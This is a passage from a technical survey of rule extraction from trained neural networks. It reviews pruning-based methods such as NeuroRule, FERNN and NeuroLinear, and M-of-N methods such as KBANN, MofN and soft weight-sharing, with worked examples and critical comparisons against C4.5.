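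A simpler explanation is that the factor of four comes from a difference in scale. A hyperbolic tangent unit is equivalent to a logistic unit with doubled incoming weights, whose output is then doubled and shifted by a constant. A logistic network that computes the same function therefore has weights twice as large in both layers. Their products are four times as large, which exactly cancels the looser limit. The advantage Goh and Abidi found probably comes from training, because the penalty treats the two sets of weights differently.

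They also found that the penalty easily disrupted training. When they measured the error by squared differences instead of logarithms, no network with a penalty learned the larger data set. Even with the logarithmic error, training failed once the penalty strength exceeded 0.02.

### An example with 87 inputs

Lu and colleagues demonstrate their method on "Function 2", one of ten artificial problems from earlier database research. Each record describes a person by nine attributes: salary, commission, age, education level, make of car, zip code, house value, years of home ownership and size of loan. A person belongs to Group A if one of these conditions holds, and otherwise to Group B:

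- age under 40 and salary from 50,000 to 100,000;
- age from 40 to 59 and salary from 75,000 to 125,000;
- age 60 or over and salary from 25,000 to 75,000.

Lu and colleagues used a training set of 1,000 records and added some noise to it (a "perturbation factor" of 5%). They divided each numerical attribute into intervals and represented it by several yes/no inputs. Salary, for example, has six inputs, in steps of 25,000. Only the last is on for a salary below 25,000, the last two are on from 25,000 to just under 50,000, and so on, so each input stands for a condition such as "salary at least 50,000". This gave 86 inputs, plus one fixed at 1 whose weights serve as the threshold terms of the hidden units.

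With four hidden units and two output units, the network started with 4 × (87 + 2) = 356 connections. (The paper prints 386, which does not agree with its own formula.) Pruning with an accuracy floor of 90% left seven inputs, three hidden units and 17 connections. Six of these connect the hidden units to the outputs, and the other eleven come from the inputs:

| Hidden unit | Inputs still connected to it | Clusters of output values |
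|---|---|---|
| h₁ | salary at least 125,000; commission above zero; age at least 40; age at least 60 | −1, 0, 1 |
| h₂ | salary at least 100,000; age at least 40 | 0, 1 |
| h₃ | salary at least 25,000; salary at least 50,000; commission above zero; age at least 40; age at least 60 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

Pruning removes about 95% of the connections, but Lu and colleagues write that "it is still very difficult to articulate the network". One reason they give is that a unit with n yes/no inputs can receive up to 2ⁿ different patterns, and they warn that the rules can be long or complex even if n is only 7. The other is that the hidden units' outputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

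The clusters in the table address the second difficulty. For each hidden unit, the program goes through the training cases in order. If the unit's output is within a distance ε of an existing cluster, it joins the nearest one; otherwise it starts a new cluster. Once all cases are assigned, the program replaces every output by its cluster average and tests whether the network is still accurate enough. If it isn't, the program reduces ε and starts again. Here ε = 0.6 was small enough.

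Three, two and three clusters make 18 combinations. The output layer assigns five of them to Group A, and three rules cover these five:

- if h₂ = 0 and h₃ = −1, then Group A;
- if h₁ = −1 and h₂ = 1 and h₃ = −1, then Group A;
- if h₁ = −1 and h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 0.24, then Group A.

When h₁ is −1 and h₂ is 0, the network predicts Group A if h₃ is 0.24 but Group B if it is 1, so treating h₃ as either on or off would have lost one of the rules.

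Next, the program needs to know which inputs produce the values in these rules. Lu and colleagues obtain the following conditions:

| Value | Produced by |
|---|---|
| h₁ = −1 | a commission; or no commission, age 40 to 59 and salary under 125,000 |
| h₂ = 0 | age under 40 and salary under 100,000 |
| h₂ = 1 | age at least 40; or salary at least 100,000 |
| h₃ = −1 | no commission; or age at least 60 and salary at least 25,000 |
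| h₃ = 0.24 | a commission, age under 40 and salary at least 50,000; or a commission, age at least 60 and salary under 25,000 |

(In the text of the paper, the input for "age at least 40" is said to be 1 for people aged 20 to 40. The coding and the rules both require it to be 0.)

Substitution produces more candidate rules than useful ones. In the first class rule, h₂ = 0 requires an age under 40, so h₃ can be −1 only through "no commission", because the alternative requires an age of at least 60. The second class rule has two options for each hidden unit, giving eight combinations. Four are self-contradictory. One describes people who earn at least 100,000 and receive a commission, and the data contain no such people. Another is a special case of one of the two that remain. The last class rule yields one usable combination.

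### The rules and the true function

The four extracted rules cover Group A, and everyone else goes to Group B by default:

| Age | True salary range for Group A | Extracted rules for Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 | salary under 100,000 and no commission; or salary from 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 | salary under 125,000 and no commission |
| 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 | salary at least 25,000 and a commission |

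Commission appears in three of the four rules, although the true function does not use it. In these data, people have no commission exactly when they earn at least 75,000. The pruned network has no input for "salary at least 75,000" and uses commission instead. Given this link, the rules are equivalent to the true function.

The rules also correctly describe the network, which does rely on commission. But someone who didn't know how the data were made might conclude that commission determines who belongs to Group A. If highly paid people began to receive commissions, the rules would start to fail.

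The pruned network correctly classified 96.3% of the training records and 100% of the test records. Networks rarely do better on new cases. Noise in the training records probably explains the difference, since even a rule set identical to the true function gets some noisy records wrong.

### How the rules compared with decision trees

Lu and colleagues compared NeuroRule with the decision-tree program C4.5 on eight of the ten problems. They left out the other two because nearly all the records fell into one class. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test records that each method classified correctly.

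| Function | Pruned network | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 89.7 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| 6 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| 9 | 90.9 | 91.8 |

The networks did better on three problems and C4.5 on four, and they tied on one. Lu and colleagues call the two comparable when they discuss the table. These figures don't support the stronger claim in their introduction, that the extracted rules usually have a lower error rate than those from decision trees.

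Pruning caused part of the networks' error. Lu and colleagues say the networks were more accurate before pruning. On four of the problems, it left accuracy on the training records less than one percentage point above the 90% floor. A higher floor would have kept more connections and probably led to longer rules.

NeuroRule has a clearer advantage in the length of its rule lists. For Function 2, C4.5's rule generator produced 18 rules, eight of them for Group A, while NeuroRule produced four and a default. For Function 4, C4.5 produced 20 rules, ten of them for Group A, while NeuroRule produced five. One of C4.5's rules for Function 4 depended on the make of car, which is irrelevant to that function.

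However, the coding of the inputs helped NeuroRule. All the salary limits in Function 2 are multiples of 25,000, and the age limits are 40 and 60. Lu and colleagues chose intervals with boundaries at exactly these values. C4.5 had to find the limits in the noisy numbers, and got 98,469 instead of 100,000 and 45,910 instead of 50,000. Two of its eight Group A rules cover only thin slices beside a true limit, such as salaries between 23,873 and 26,812. On real data nobody knows the right boundaries in advance, so the difference in length would probably be smaller.

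Function 4 is harder because the salary limits depend on education (levels 0 to 4) as well as on age. Lu and colleagues tested each of the five rules on 10,000 new records. The last column of the table comes from comparing the rules with the true function.

| Rule for Group A | Records covered | Correct | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40 to 59, education 0 or 1, salary 75,000 to 100,000 | 239 | 100% | nowhere |
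| Age under 60, education 2 to 4, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 1,463 | 92.3% | age 40 to 59, education 4, salary under 75,000 |
| Age under 60, education 0 or 1, salary 50,000 to 75,000 | 503 | 78.3% | age 40 to 59, education 0 |
| Age 60 or over, education 0 or 1, salary under 75,000 | 597 | 89.4% | salary under 25,000 |
| Age 60 or over, education 2 to 4, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 802 | 100% | nowhere |

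Together the rules assign 3,604 people to Group A, about 92% of them correctly. These figures don't count the members of Group A whom no rule covers, such as people under 40 with education 0 or 1 and a salary between 25,000 and 50,000.

All these results measure accuracy. Lu and colleagues say that extraction preserves the accuracy of the pruned network, but they don't report how often the rules and the network agree on individual records. The pruned network also differs from the one the user first trained. The original was more accurate, so the two must have disagreed on some records. This hardly matters to someone who wants good rules about the data, which was the aim of NeuroRule, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why a network already in use makes its predictions.

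*Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995) makes a more cautious comparison with decision trees, finding the extracted rules comparable in accuracy, number and average length. NeuroRule was also slower than C4.5, even though Lu and colleagues had replaced ordinary gradient descent with a faster training procedure.

### Splitting a hidden unit that still has too many inputs

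Pruning reduces the total number of connections but doesn't limit how many any one unit keeps, so a hidden unit may still have, say, twenty inputs. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, dealt with such units by training another network to reproduce their behaviour.

Suppose the unit's outputs fall into three clusters. The program builds a subnetwork with the same twenty inputs, a new hidden layer, and three output units, one for each cluster. If the original unit's output on a training case falls into the second cluster, the targets for that case are 0, 1 and 0. The program then trains and prunes the subnetwork and extracts rules from it, as it did with the main network. If a hidden unit in the subnetwork still has too many inputs, the program splits that unit as well. It stops when every unit has few inputs or when a new subnetwork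 no longer simplifies things.

The original unit adds up all twenty inputs. The subnetwork can split this computation among several hidden units that each need only a few inputs, which makes their rules easier to find. But the subnetwork learns to reproduce the original unit only on the training cases, so it can introduce new errors. The final substitution also has to pass through another layer of rules. And if the original unit's output depends on how many of the twenty conditions hold, the list of conjunctive rules will be long whichever way the program derives it.

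Lu and colleagues needed splitting for only one of their problems, a genetic classification task with 60 attributes. Setiono tested it on real data from molecular biology and signal processing and reported reasonably compact rule sets with high accuracy.

### FERNN: extracting rules without retraining

Retraining after every round of deletions is slow. FERNN, a method from 2000, avoids retraining by leaving the trained network unchanged and looking for the parts that matter.

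It begins with the hidden units. For each one, it looks for the boundary that best separates the classes, so that cases with outputs above the boundary mostly belong to one class and cases below it to the other. It measures the separation by information gain, the amount by which uncertainty about the class falls once one knows on which side of the boundary a case lies. If a share p of the cases belongs to the first of two classes, the uncertainty in bits is

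−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

With 100 cases, half in each class, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a boundary puts 45 cases of the first class and 5 of the second on one side, and the reverse on the other, the uncertainty drops to 0.47 bits on both sides and the gain is 0.53. If each side has a 30 to 20 mix instead, the gain is only 0.03. FERNN keeps the hidden units with a high gain and ignores the others.

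For each unit that it keeps, FERNN treats the inputs with large connection weights as relevant. It then uses those inputs to write rules that separate the unit's outputs above the boundary from those below it. In the experiments, the resulting decision trees were about as large and accurate as those from a method that prunes and retrains.

Since all that matters is which side of the boundary a case falls on, FERNN can ignore a small weight that never moves a case across it. But without retraining, the other weights can't be adjusted to compensate for a connection that FERNN wrongly ignores. Its success therefore depends on how clearly the initial training separated large weights from small ones. Skipping retraining also means that the rules describe the network the user trained.

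### Heart disease and breast cancer

This family of methods had trouble with measurements such as blood pressure, which are common in medical records. Setiono and Liu acknowledge that their earlier algorithm works only with yes/no inputs, so someone has to divide each measurement into intervals before training. Every rule then compares one measurement at a time with a fixed limit. If a diagnosis depends on a combination of two measurements, it may take many such rules to approximate it. Their NeuroLinear therefore feeds the measurements to the network directly, and its rules can include conditions on weighted sums of them.

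They trained the heart-disease network on 90% of 297 patients, described by 13 attributes. Of the two hidden units that remained after pruning, one had a single input, the patient's sex, and the other had seven. Two rules and a default reproduced the pruned network's accuracy, which was 86% on the training patients and 80% on the 30 or so others. That is a very short list, but the main condition in it is

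71.02a + 138.20b − P − 47.83c − 21.87D + 65.93e + 100.36f ≥ −53.95,

where P is the resting blood pressure, D is a measurement from an exercise electrocardiogram, and the other letters are yes/no inputs. This is the second hidden unit's weighted sum rewritten in the original units of measurement, so it is no easier to understand than the unit itself.

To make it readable, Setiono and Liu fix the yes/no inputs and write a separate rule set for each combination. For a man with chest pain of type 3 and the remaining yes/no inputs at 0, the network predicts no disease if P + 21.87D is at most 124.97. They count 24 combinations but leave out one of the yes/no inputs, and including it gives 48. In two of the four rule sets they print, the rule for "no disease" can never apply. It requires P + 21.87D to be at most 90.07 in one case and 53.95 in the other, but the lowest blood pressure in the data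 is 94 and D is never negative. The network therefore predicts disease for every patient covered by those two rule sets, which is not obvious from the printed rules.

Setiono also applied pruning and clustering to breast cancer diagnosis. For the data, doctors took samples of breast tissue with a fine needle, and specialists scored nine features of the cells, such as uniformity of size, from 1 to 10. In a follow-up study, *Generating concise and accurate classification rules for breast cancer diagnosis* (Setiono, 2000), he made both the networks and the rules more accurate by selecting the relevant features before training and removing samples with missing values.

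The first of these steps does in advance part of what pruning is meant to do afterwards. Its benefit suggests that pruning alone had not dealt with the irrelevant features well enough. The second step makes the results harder to compare with those of the earlier study, because the set of patients is different, and the rules don't directly cover cases where a score is missing.

### Leaving the interpretation to a person

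Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev, in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, describe a similar approach in which the user controls the pruning and reads the rules by hand. Their program can delete inputs, units, connections and threshold terms in any order. It can also limit the fan-in directly, by lowering the maximum number of connections into any unit to, for example, two or three. Finally, it can replace the weights with a few fixed values, ideally −1 and 1, and the S-shaped functions with step functions.

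The program decides what to delete by estimating how much each deletion would change the error. It multiplies the slope of the error with respect to a weight by the proposed change in that weight. At the end of training, the slope is zero for every weight, so this estimate would make every deletion look harmless. The program therefore shifts the weights slightly at random several times and averages the slopes at these nearby points. It deletes one element at a time, retrains after each deletion, and stops when retraining can no longer bring every training case within the required accuracy.

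The user then interprets the network layer by layer. Since the meaning of the inputs is known, the user can name the output of each unit in the first layer, then use those names to interpret the second layer, and so on. Gorban and his co-authors compare this to a doctor grouping symptoms into syndromes. A program can write down the if-then rules automatically, but they think the hardest part is saying what the rules mean, which only someone who knows the subject can do. They report building dozens of expert systems this way.

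They also found that networks with the same initial architecture often lead to different rules. They do not consider this a defect, because a person can compare the rule sets and combine the best parts into a new one. The combined set may explain the data better, but it no longer describes any of the networks it came from.

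## Grouping similar weights into M-of-N rules

Pruning makes a unit easier to describe by removing some of its inputs. Giving many inputs the same weight also helps, because it then matters only how many of those inputs are active, not which ones. Blasig got equal weights by forcing them to fixed values during training. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, instead started from networks whose weights already fell into groups, because they had built them from rules.

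### KBANN: building a network from rules

KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks) starts with rules that experts believe are roughly right. It translates them into a network and trains the network on examples to correct the rules. A separate program can then turn the trained network back into rules.

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give the translation. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit. Each condition becomes a connection with a weight of 4, or −4 if the condition is a "not". A rule with P positive conditions gets a threshold term of −4 · (P − ½). For the rule "if B and C and D and not E, then A", the total is

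4B + 4C + 4D − 4E − 10.

The unit's net input is 2 if the rule applies, giving a logistic output of about 0.88, and at most −2 otherwise, giving an output of at most 0.12. When any one of several conditions is enough to establish a conclusion, each weight is 4 and the threshold term is −2. If two rules with multiple conditions lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit. Otherwise, some conditions from each rule could together turn the conclusion on when neither rule applies.

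The program then adds the inputs that the rules leave out and connects every unit to all units in the layer below, with weights near zero. These connections let training pick up conditions that the experts missed. But training is better at removing conditions than at finding them. In *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1992) reports that Towell could make a rule set 50% longer with useless conditions before KBANN did worse than an ordinary network, but could delete only a quarter of the conditions before this happened. KBANN's advantage over ordinary networks was largest with few training examples and disappeared with many.

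The hidden units start out with names, such as "B" or "binding site", which helps rule extraction. The names are still right after training if the units have kept their meaning, and Towell and Shavlik found that they usually had. KBANN sets each weight to 4, −4 or 0 and adds a small random number before training. After training, the weights still form loose clusters.

Equal weights also make it easy for training to relax a rule. The unit in the example turns on only when all four conditions B, C, D and "not E" hold. If the threshold term rises from −10 to −6 and nothing else changes, any three of the four are enough, which makes it a 3-of-4 rule.

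### The MofN algorithm on a small unit

Towell and Shavlik's extraction algorithm, MofN, has six steps. Suppose that KBANN built a unit from the rule "if B and C and D, then A", and that after training its total is

4.1B + 3.9C + 4.0D + 2.1E + 1.9F + 0.2G + 0.1H − 7.

| Step | Result for this unit |
|---|---|
| 1. Cluster similar weights | {B, C, D}, {E, F} and {G, H} |
| 2. Replace each weight by its cluster's average | 4.0, 2.0 and 0.15 |
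| 3. Eliminate clusters that make no difference | {G, H} disappears |
| 4. Retrain the threshold terms, keeping the weights fixed | −7 can stay |
| 5. Write the unit as a rule | A if 4 × (number true of B, C, D) + 2 × (number true of E, F) > 7 |
| 6. Simplify | A if at least 2 of {B, C, D}; or A if at least 1 of {B, C, D}, and E and F |

In the first step, every weight begins as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other.

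The third step uses two tests, the first of which is arithmetic. Without G and H, the weighted inputs can add up to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. G and H add at most 0.3, which cannot raise a sum of 6 above 7, so the program can safely delete them.

The second test uses the training examples. For each example, the program sets one cluster's input to zero and checks whether the unit switches. It deletes any cluster that never switches the unit when zeroed. In the unit above, E and F matter only if both are true and exactly one of B, C and D is. If no training example has that combination, the program deletes E and F and the rule shrinks to "at least 2 of {B, C, D}". The shorter rule no longer matches the unit on every possible input.

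Retraining the threshold terms corrects some of the errors that averaging introduces. Suppose the threshold term had been −8. Before averaging, B, E and F gave 8.1 and turned the unit on, while C, E and F gave 7.9 and did not. After averaging, both combinations give 8, and neither turns it on. A threshold term of −7.5 would turn it on for both. Neither value reproduces the original unit, so retraining can only settle on the one that fits the training examples better. During this step, the program also makes the logistic function steeper, so that each unit's output is closer to fully on or fully off.

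The last step can produce several M-of-N rules from one weighted sum. If a sum would need more than five rules, the program leaves it as it is.

A complete list of conjunctive rules for the unit would have six entries: the three pairs from B, C and D, and each of B, C and D together with E and F. An exhaustive version of SUBSET, Towell and Shavlik's program for the subset method, would have to consider up to 128 sets of connections to find them. MofN only has to consider the number of true inputs in each cluster, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections into a unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

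This saving depends on weights sharing clusters. If every weight had its own cluster, there would again be 128 combinations, and the weighted sum in step 5 would be no simpler than the original unit.

### Accuracy on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to begin reading a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The experts' rules required matches in two binding regions, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, and a suitable twist of the DNA between them (its "conformation"). These rules were so strict that they accepted none of the 106 sequences. The second problem was to find the boundaries between exons and introns, as in Blasig's experiment. The experts' rules classified 61% of the 1,000 examples correctly.

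They compared MofN with SUBSET and three programs that do not use a network. EITHER edits the experts' rules directly. C4.5 learns from the examples alone, and LINUS gives C4.5 the conclusions of the experts' rules as extra features. Each result is an average over ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

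- On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from any other program, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. SUBSET did about as well as EITHER, C4.5 and LINUS.
- On exon and intron boundaries, the MofN rules, the networks, C4.5 and LINUS were statistically indistinguishable. SUBSET was much worse. (EITHER could not handle this problem because the experts' rules contained negations.)

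The second result weakens the case for using a network, since C4.5 did as well on that problem without one and without expert rules. Towell and Shavlik suggest that M-of-N rules suit promoters because a protein can bond with the DNA at several sites, and the promoter works if enough of these bonds form. They accept that MofN may be unusually well suited to DNA sequences and that it needed tests on other kinds of data.

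They also measured fidelity, though only on the training examples.

| Problem and method | Overall agreement with the network | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Exon/intron, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Exon/intron, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

(The first figure is slightly too high, since the overall agreement cannot exceed both of the figures it combines.)

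The overall figures for MofN are high mainly because the networks made few mistakes on these examples. When a network made a mistake, the rules usually gave a different answer. This makes the rules better classifiers, but they usually can't explain why the network misclassified a sequence.

### Why rules can be more accurate than their network

In an earlier round of tests, the extracted rules were more accurate than the networks on new promoter sequences. Towell and Shavlik then changed the training to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. The rules' advantage disappeared because the networks improved while the rules' accuracy stayed about the same. Towell and Shavlik concluded that extraction works like severe pruning, because it removes small weights that had fitted those accidental features.

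They found more evidence in the "MONK's problems", two artificial tasks with known answers. Each concerns 432 imaginary robots described by six features. In the second task, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, but a single M-of-N description can say that at least 2 of the six conditions hold, and not at least 3.

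Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN damaged versions of the correct rules. They then enlarged the training set to find how many examples the network and each set of extracted rules needed to classify all 432 robots correctly. In all but one of the versions they compared, MofN needed fewer examples than the network. Whenever MofN learned the second task, its rules were exactly the correct ones. SUBSET was erratic. It occasionally needed fewer examples than the network, but in one case it never learned the first task, which the network learned reliably from half of the robots.

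The experiment also shows a disadvantage of starting from rules. For seven of the 15 damaged versions of the second task, the network could not learn even its training examples. Replacing one necessary condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network with random initial weights learned the task from 47% of the robots.

### The size of the rule sets, and rules that were weighted sums

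SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for exon and intron boundaries. MofN produced fewer rules than the experts had written, with about as many conditions in total. But Towell and Shavlik counted the MofN rules before simplifying them, when each unit had one rule, however complicated.

Their list for promoters shows why this matters. It has one rule saying that a promoter needs both binding regions, and eight rules for recognising the regions. Five of these eight are weighted sums compared with a threshold. One rule for the region near position −10 gives points for the letters at four positions, and applies if the total is more than 10:

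| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| −12 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

The best match is T, A, A, T, with 15.2 points. The experts' version of this rule requires all four letters. The extracted rule still applies with a C at position −13, which lowers the total to 11.4 points, but not with an A there, which lowers it to 8.4.

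This is much simpler than a network with 3,000 connections, and biologists would recognise the format because they use similar tables, called "weight matrices". But it is still a weighted sum, only with fewer distinct weights, so a reader has to add up points to find out which sequences qualify. Towell and Shavlik call these rules "somewhat murky" and say they were not completely satisfied with how easy the rules were to understand.

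Individual SUBSET rules are easier to understand. But to get a list short enough to print, Towell and Shavlik had to limit the search so severely that the rules were wrong about a quarter of the time. Even this list was repetitive. For example, three of its rules together only require that two out of three intermediate conditions hold.

The MofN rules for promoters showed that the trained network had dropped the experts' rules about conformation entirely. EITHER also dropped them, and LINUS seldom used them, so the omission probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of the extraction method.

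### Hidden units that did not come from a rule

Experts' rules can lack concepts that a network needs. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) therefore added hidden units with small random weights to the exon/intron network. Each new unit received a window of 20 letters and fed only one output. These units made both the network and the extracted rules more accurate, and the rules made slightly fewer errors than the network on new examples.

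The new units were harder to translate than the old ones. They had no names, so Towell and colleagues labelled them by the part of the sequence they covered. The signs of their weights were arbitrary, which led to rules full of double negatives until the program reversed some of the units. Their outputs did not always settle near 0 or 1, so the researchers sometimes had to steepen the logistic function gradually during training.

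The resulting rules were short, with at most six conditions each in the printed set. One has conditions for C, A and G in the three positions just before the boundary. Most of the conditions were also stable, with 14 of the 20 appearing in at least seven of the ten cross-validation runs. But the printed rules leave out the weights on the conditions, so they look simpler than they are. These units also received only a narrow window of inputs and worked alongside units that came from rules, whereas in an ordinary network every hidden unit starts with random weights and usually receives all the inputs.

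### Soft weight-sharing

MofN had worked only on knowledge-based networks. According to Craven, Towell found that it did not produce small sets of accurate rules from conventional networks. In *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1993) tried to extend MofN to conventional networks by training them with soft weight-sharing, a penalty that pulls the weights into clusters.

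The penalty comes from Nowlan and Hinton, in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, who wanted networks that predict better from few examples. It treats the weights as if they came from a mixture of several bell curves (Gaussians). In Craven's notation, the quantity to minimise is

λE − Σᵢ log( Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ) ),

where E is the training error, pⱼ(wᵢ) is the height of the jth curve at the weight wᵢ, and πⱼ is that curve's share of the mixture. The shares add up to 1. The penalty is low if every weight lies close to the centre of some curve. Here λ multiplies the error, so a larger λ makes the penalty less important.

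The penalty pulls a weight w with a force of

Σⱼ rⱼ(w) · (μⱼ − w)/σⱼ²,

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the centre and width of the jth curve, and rⱼ(w) is the probability, given the mixture, that w came from that curve. Take two curves with equal shares and a width of 0.5, centred on 0 and 4. A weight of 3.5 almost certainly belongs to the second, which pulls it towards 4 with a force of 0.5/0.25 = 2. A weight of 0.3 moves towards 0 instead. At exactly 2, the two pulls cancel, and only the training error can push the weight to one side.

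The user sets the number of curves, but training adjusts their centres, widths and shares along with the weights. The curves start wide, so the grouping is loose at first. As weights gather around a centre, the curve narrows and pulls more strongly. If the second curve's width falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its force on the weight of 3.5 rises from 2 to 8.

Nowlan and Hinton's experiments show that deleting weights is sometimes the wrong way to simplify a network. In one, the network received ten random bits and a copy of them shifted by one place, and had to identify whether the shift was left or right. After training on only 100 examples, ordinary backpropagation classified 67.3% of new cases correctly. Weight elimination, the penalty that Weigend and colleagues used, reached 89.8%, and soft weight-sharing with ten curves reached 97.1%. The weights ended up in five distinct clusters, none of them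 at zero, so many weights could be made equal but few could be deleted.

On a second task, predicting the number of sunspots, the distribution of the weights was close to a mixture of a narrow and a broad curve, both centred on zero. A penalty that removes small weights and leaves large ones alone suits this distribution, and weight elimination worked well on this task.

### Results on ordinary networks

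Nowlan and Hinton used one set of curves for the whole network. But MofN processes each unit separately and requires the weights entering that unit to form clusters, so Craven and Shavlik gave each hidden and output unit its own set of five curves.

They tested the method on promoters and on NETtalk, a task about pronouncing English text that in their version had five classes. The networks had a single hidden layer of up to 20 units, each connected to all the inputs. Craven's thesis reports averages from ten-fold cross-validation:

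| Method | NETtalk: accuracy | NETtalk: rules | NETtalk: conditions | Promoters: accuracy | Promoters: rules | Promoters: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 87.0% | – | – | 92.1% | – | – |
| MofN with soft weight-sharing | 83.0% | 17.5 | 616.1 | 88.9% | 8.2 | 119.6 |
| C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 233.5 | 466.5 | 86.5% | 23.2 | 47.3 |

(For the number of MofN conditions on NETtalk, the thesis prints 661.9 in one table and 616.1 in another. Only 616.1 fits the difference of 108 conditions that Craven gives in the text.)

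The extracted rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5's on both tasks. They were less accurate than the network by four percentage points on NETtalk, a significant difference, and by about three on promoters, which was not significant. On new examples, the rules agreed with the network in 91.5% of cases on NETtalk and 89.3% on promoters. They therefore differed from the network in about one case in ten, which is a lot if the purpose is to explain individual predictions.

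MofN needed far fewer rules than C4.5, but they were much longer. On NETtalk, MofN produced 17 rules with an average of 35 conditions each, and C4.5 produced 233 rules with an average of two. Both sets would be hard to read, and it is hard to say which is easier to understand. On promoters, where the averages were about 15 and two conditions, Craven considered the two methods roughly comparable in comprehensibility.

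### What soft weight-sharing contributed

To find out how much the special training helped, Craven also applied MofN to networks trained without soft weight-sharing. The results on NETtalk were:

| Training | Accuracy of the rules | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With soft weight-sharing | 83.0% | 17.5 | 616.1 |
| Without it | 83.1% | 16.0 | 724.5 |

Soft weight-sharing made no difference to accuracy. It reduced the number of conditions by about 108, or 15%. This reduction was statistically significant, but the rules were still very long. On promoters, the rules were essentially as accurate and as complex with it as without it, which Craven found surprising.

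The method therefore didn't need the ingredient that was supposed to make it work on ordinary networks. This is hard to reconcile with Towell's earlier failure, but MofN may create its own clusters. It merges and averages the weights whether or not they were close together after training, then retrains the threshold terms to recover some of the lost accuracy. That may have been enough to produce accurate rules on these two tasks, but it didn't produce short ones, which Towell had also asked for.

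Making weights equal also did not remove the need for pruning. Craven and Shavlik, in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction and Pruning*, added a procedure that deletes conditions from the extracted rules, and found that it made the rules easier to understand and more accurate on new cases. Setiono's *Extracting M of N Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (2000), which *Understanding the data* lists as a successor to MofN, uses a penalty term to prune a network with yes/no inputs before extracting M-of-N rules from it. Craven came to prefer his own method, Trepan, which learns a decision tree from the network's outputs and ignores the weights.

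## Matching weights to richer kinds of rules

MofN starts by grouping a unit's weights, and on DNA data it often produced a weighted sum that was hard to read. Another approach starts from a set of possible rules, computes the weights that would express each one exactly, and picks the rule whose weights are closest to the unit's own. This always produces a symbolic rule, but how well the rule fits the unit depends on which kinds of rules are available.

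### One rule in place of many

For Craven's five-input unit, one line with four conditions replaces the three conjunctive rules:

if x₁ and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}, then the output is 1.

The weights confirm this. Since x₂, x₃ and "not x₅" all count for the same amount, the total depends only on x₁ and on how many of those three conditions hold:

| | None of the three | One | Two | All three |
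|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ is yes | −7 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| x₁ is no | −13 | −9 | −5 | −1 |

The total is positive in exactly the two cells that the rule covers.

The saving is small here because the unit is small. An "at least M of N" rule replaces as many conjunctive rules as there are ways to choose M conditions from N, which is 252 for 5-of-10 and 184,756 for 10-of-20. However, Duch, Setiono and Żurada (2004) point out in *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* that although each condition is still a simple test of one feature, the set of cases that satisfy the whole rule can have a complicated shape that is difficult to analyse.

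### Templates in RuleNet

A weight template is a pattern of weights that corresponds exactly to one symbolic rule, usually with a free scale factor. *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, by McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, used templates in RuleNet, a network that learned to turn one string of four symbols into another. A typical rule is "if the first symbol belongs to category W and the third to category Y, swap the first two symbols, replace the third with *a* and copy the fourth", which turns *abcd* into *baad*. The network had to discover both the rules and the categories.

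RuleNet has one condition unit for each rule. With three categories and a string of four symbols, twelve weights lead into the unit, one for each category in each position. The template for "the second symbol belongs to category X" has a weight of φ for that category in that position, zeros everywhere else, and a threshold term of −0.5φ. If two such conditions must both hold, two weights are φ and the threshold term is −1.5φ. If either condition is enough, the same two weights are φ but the threshold term is −0.5φ.

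The training program alternates between learning and rounding. It begins with one rule and trains for 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples. Then it replaces the weights with the closest template, adds another rule and trains again, until the rules cover all the examples. Because the templates replace the trained weights, the final network computes exactly what the rules describe.

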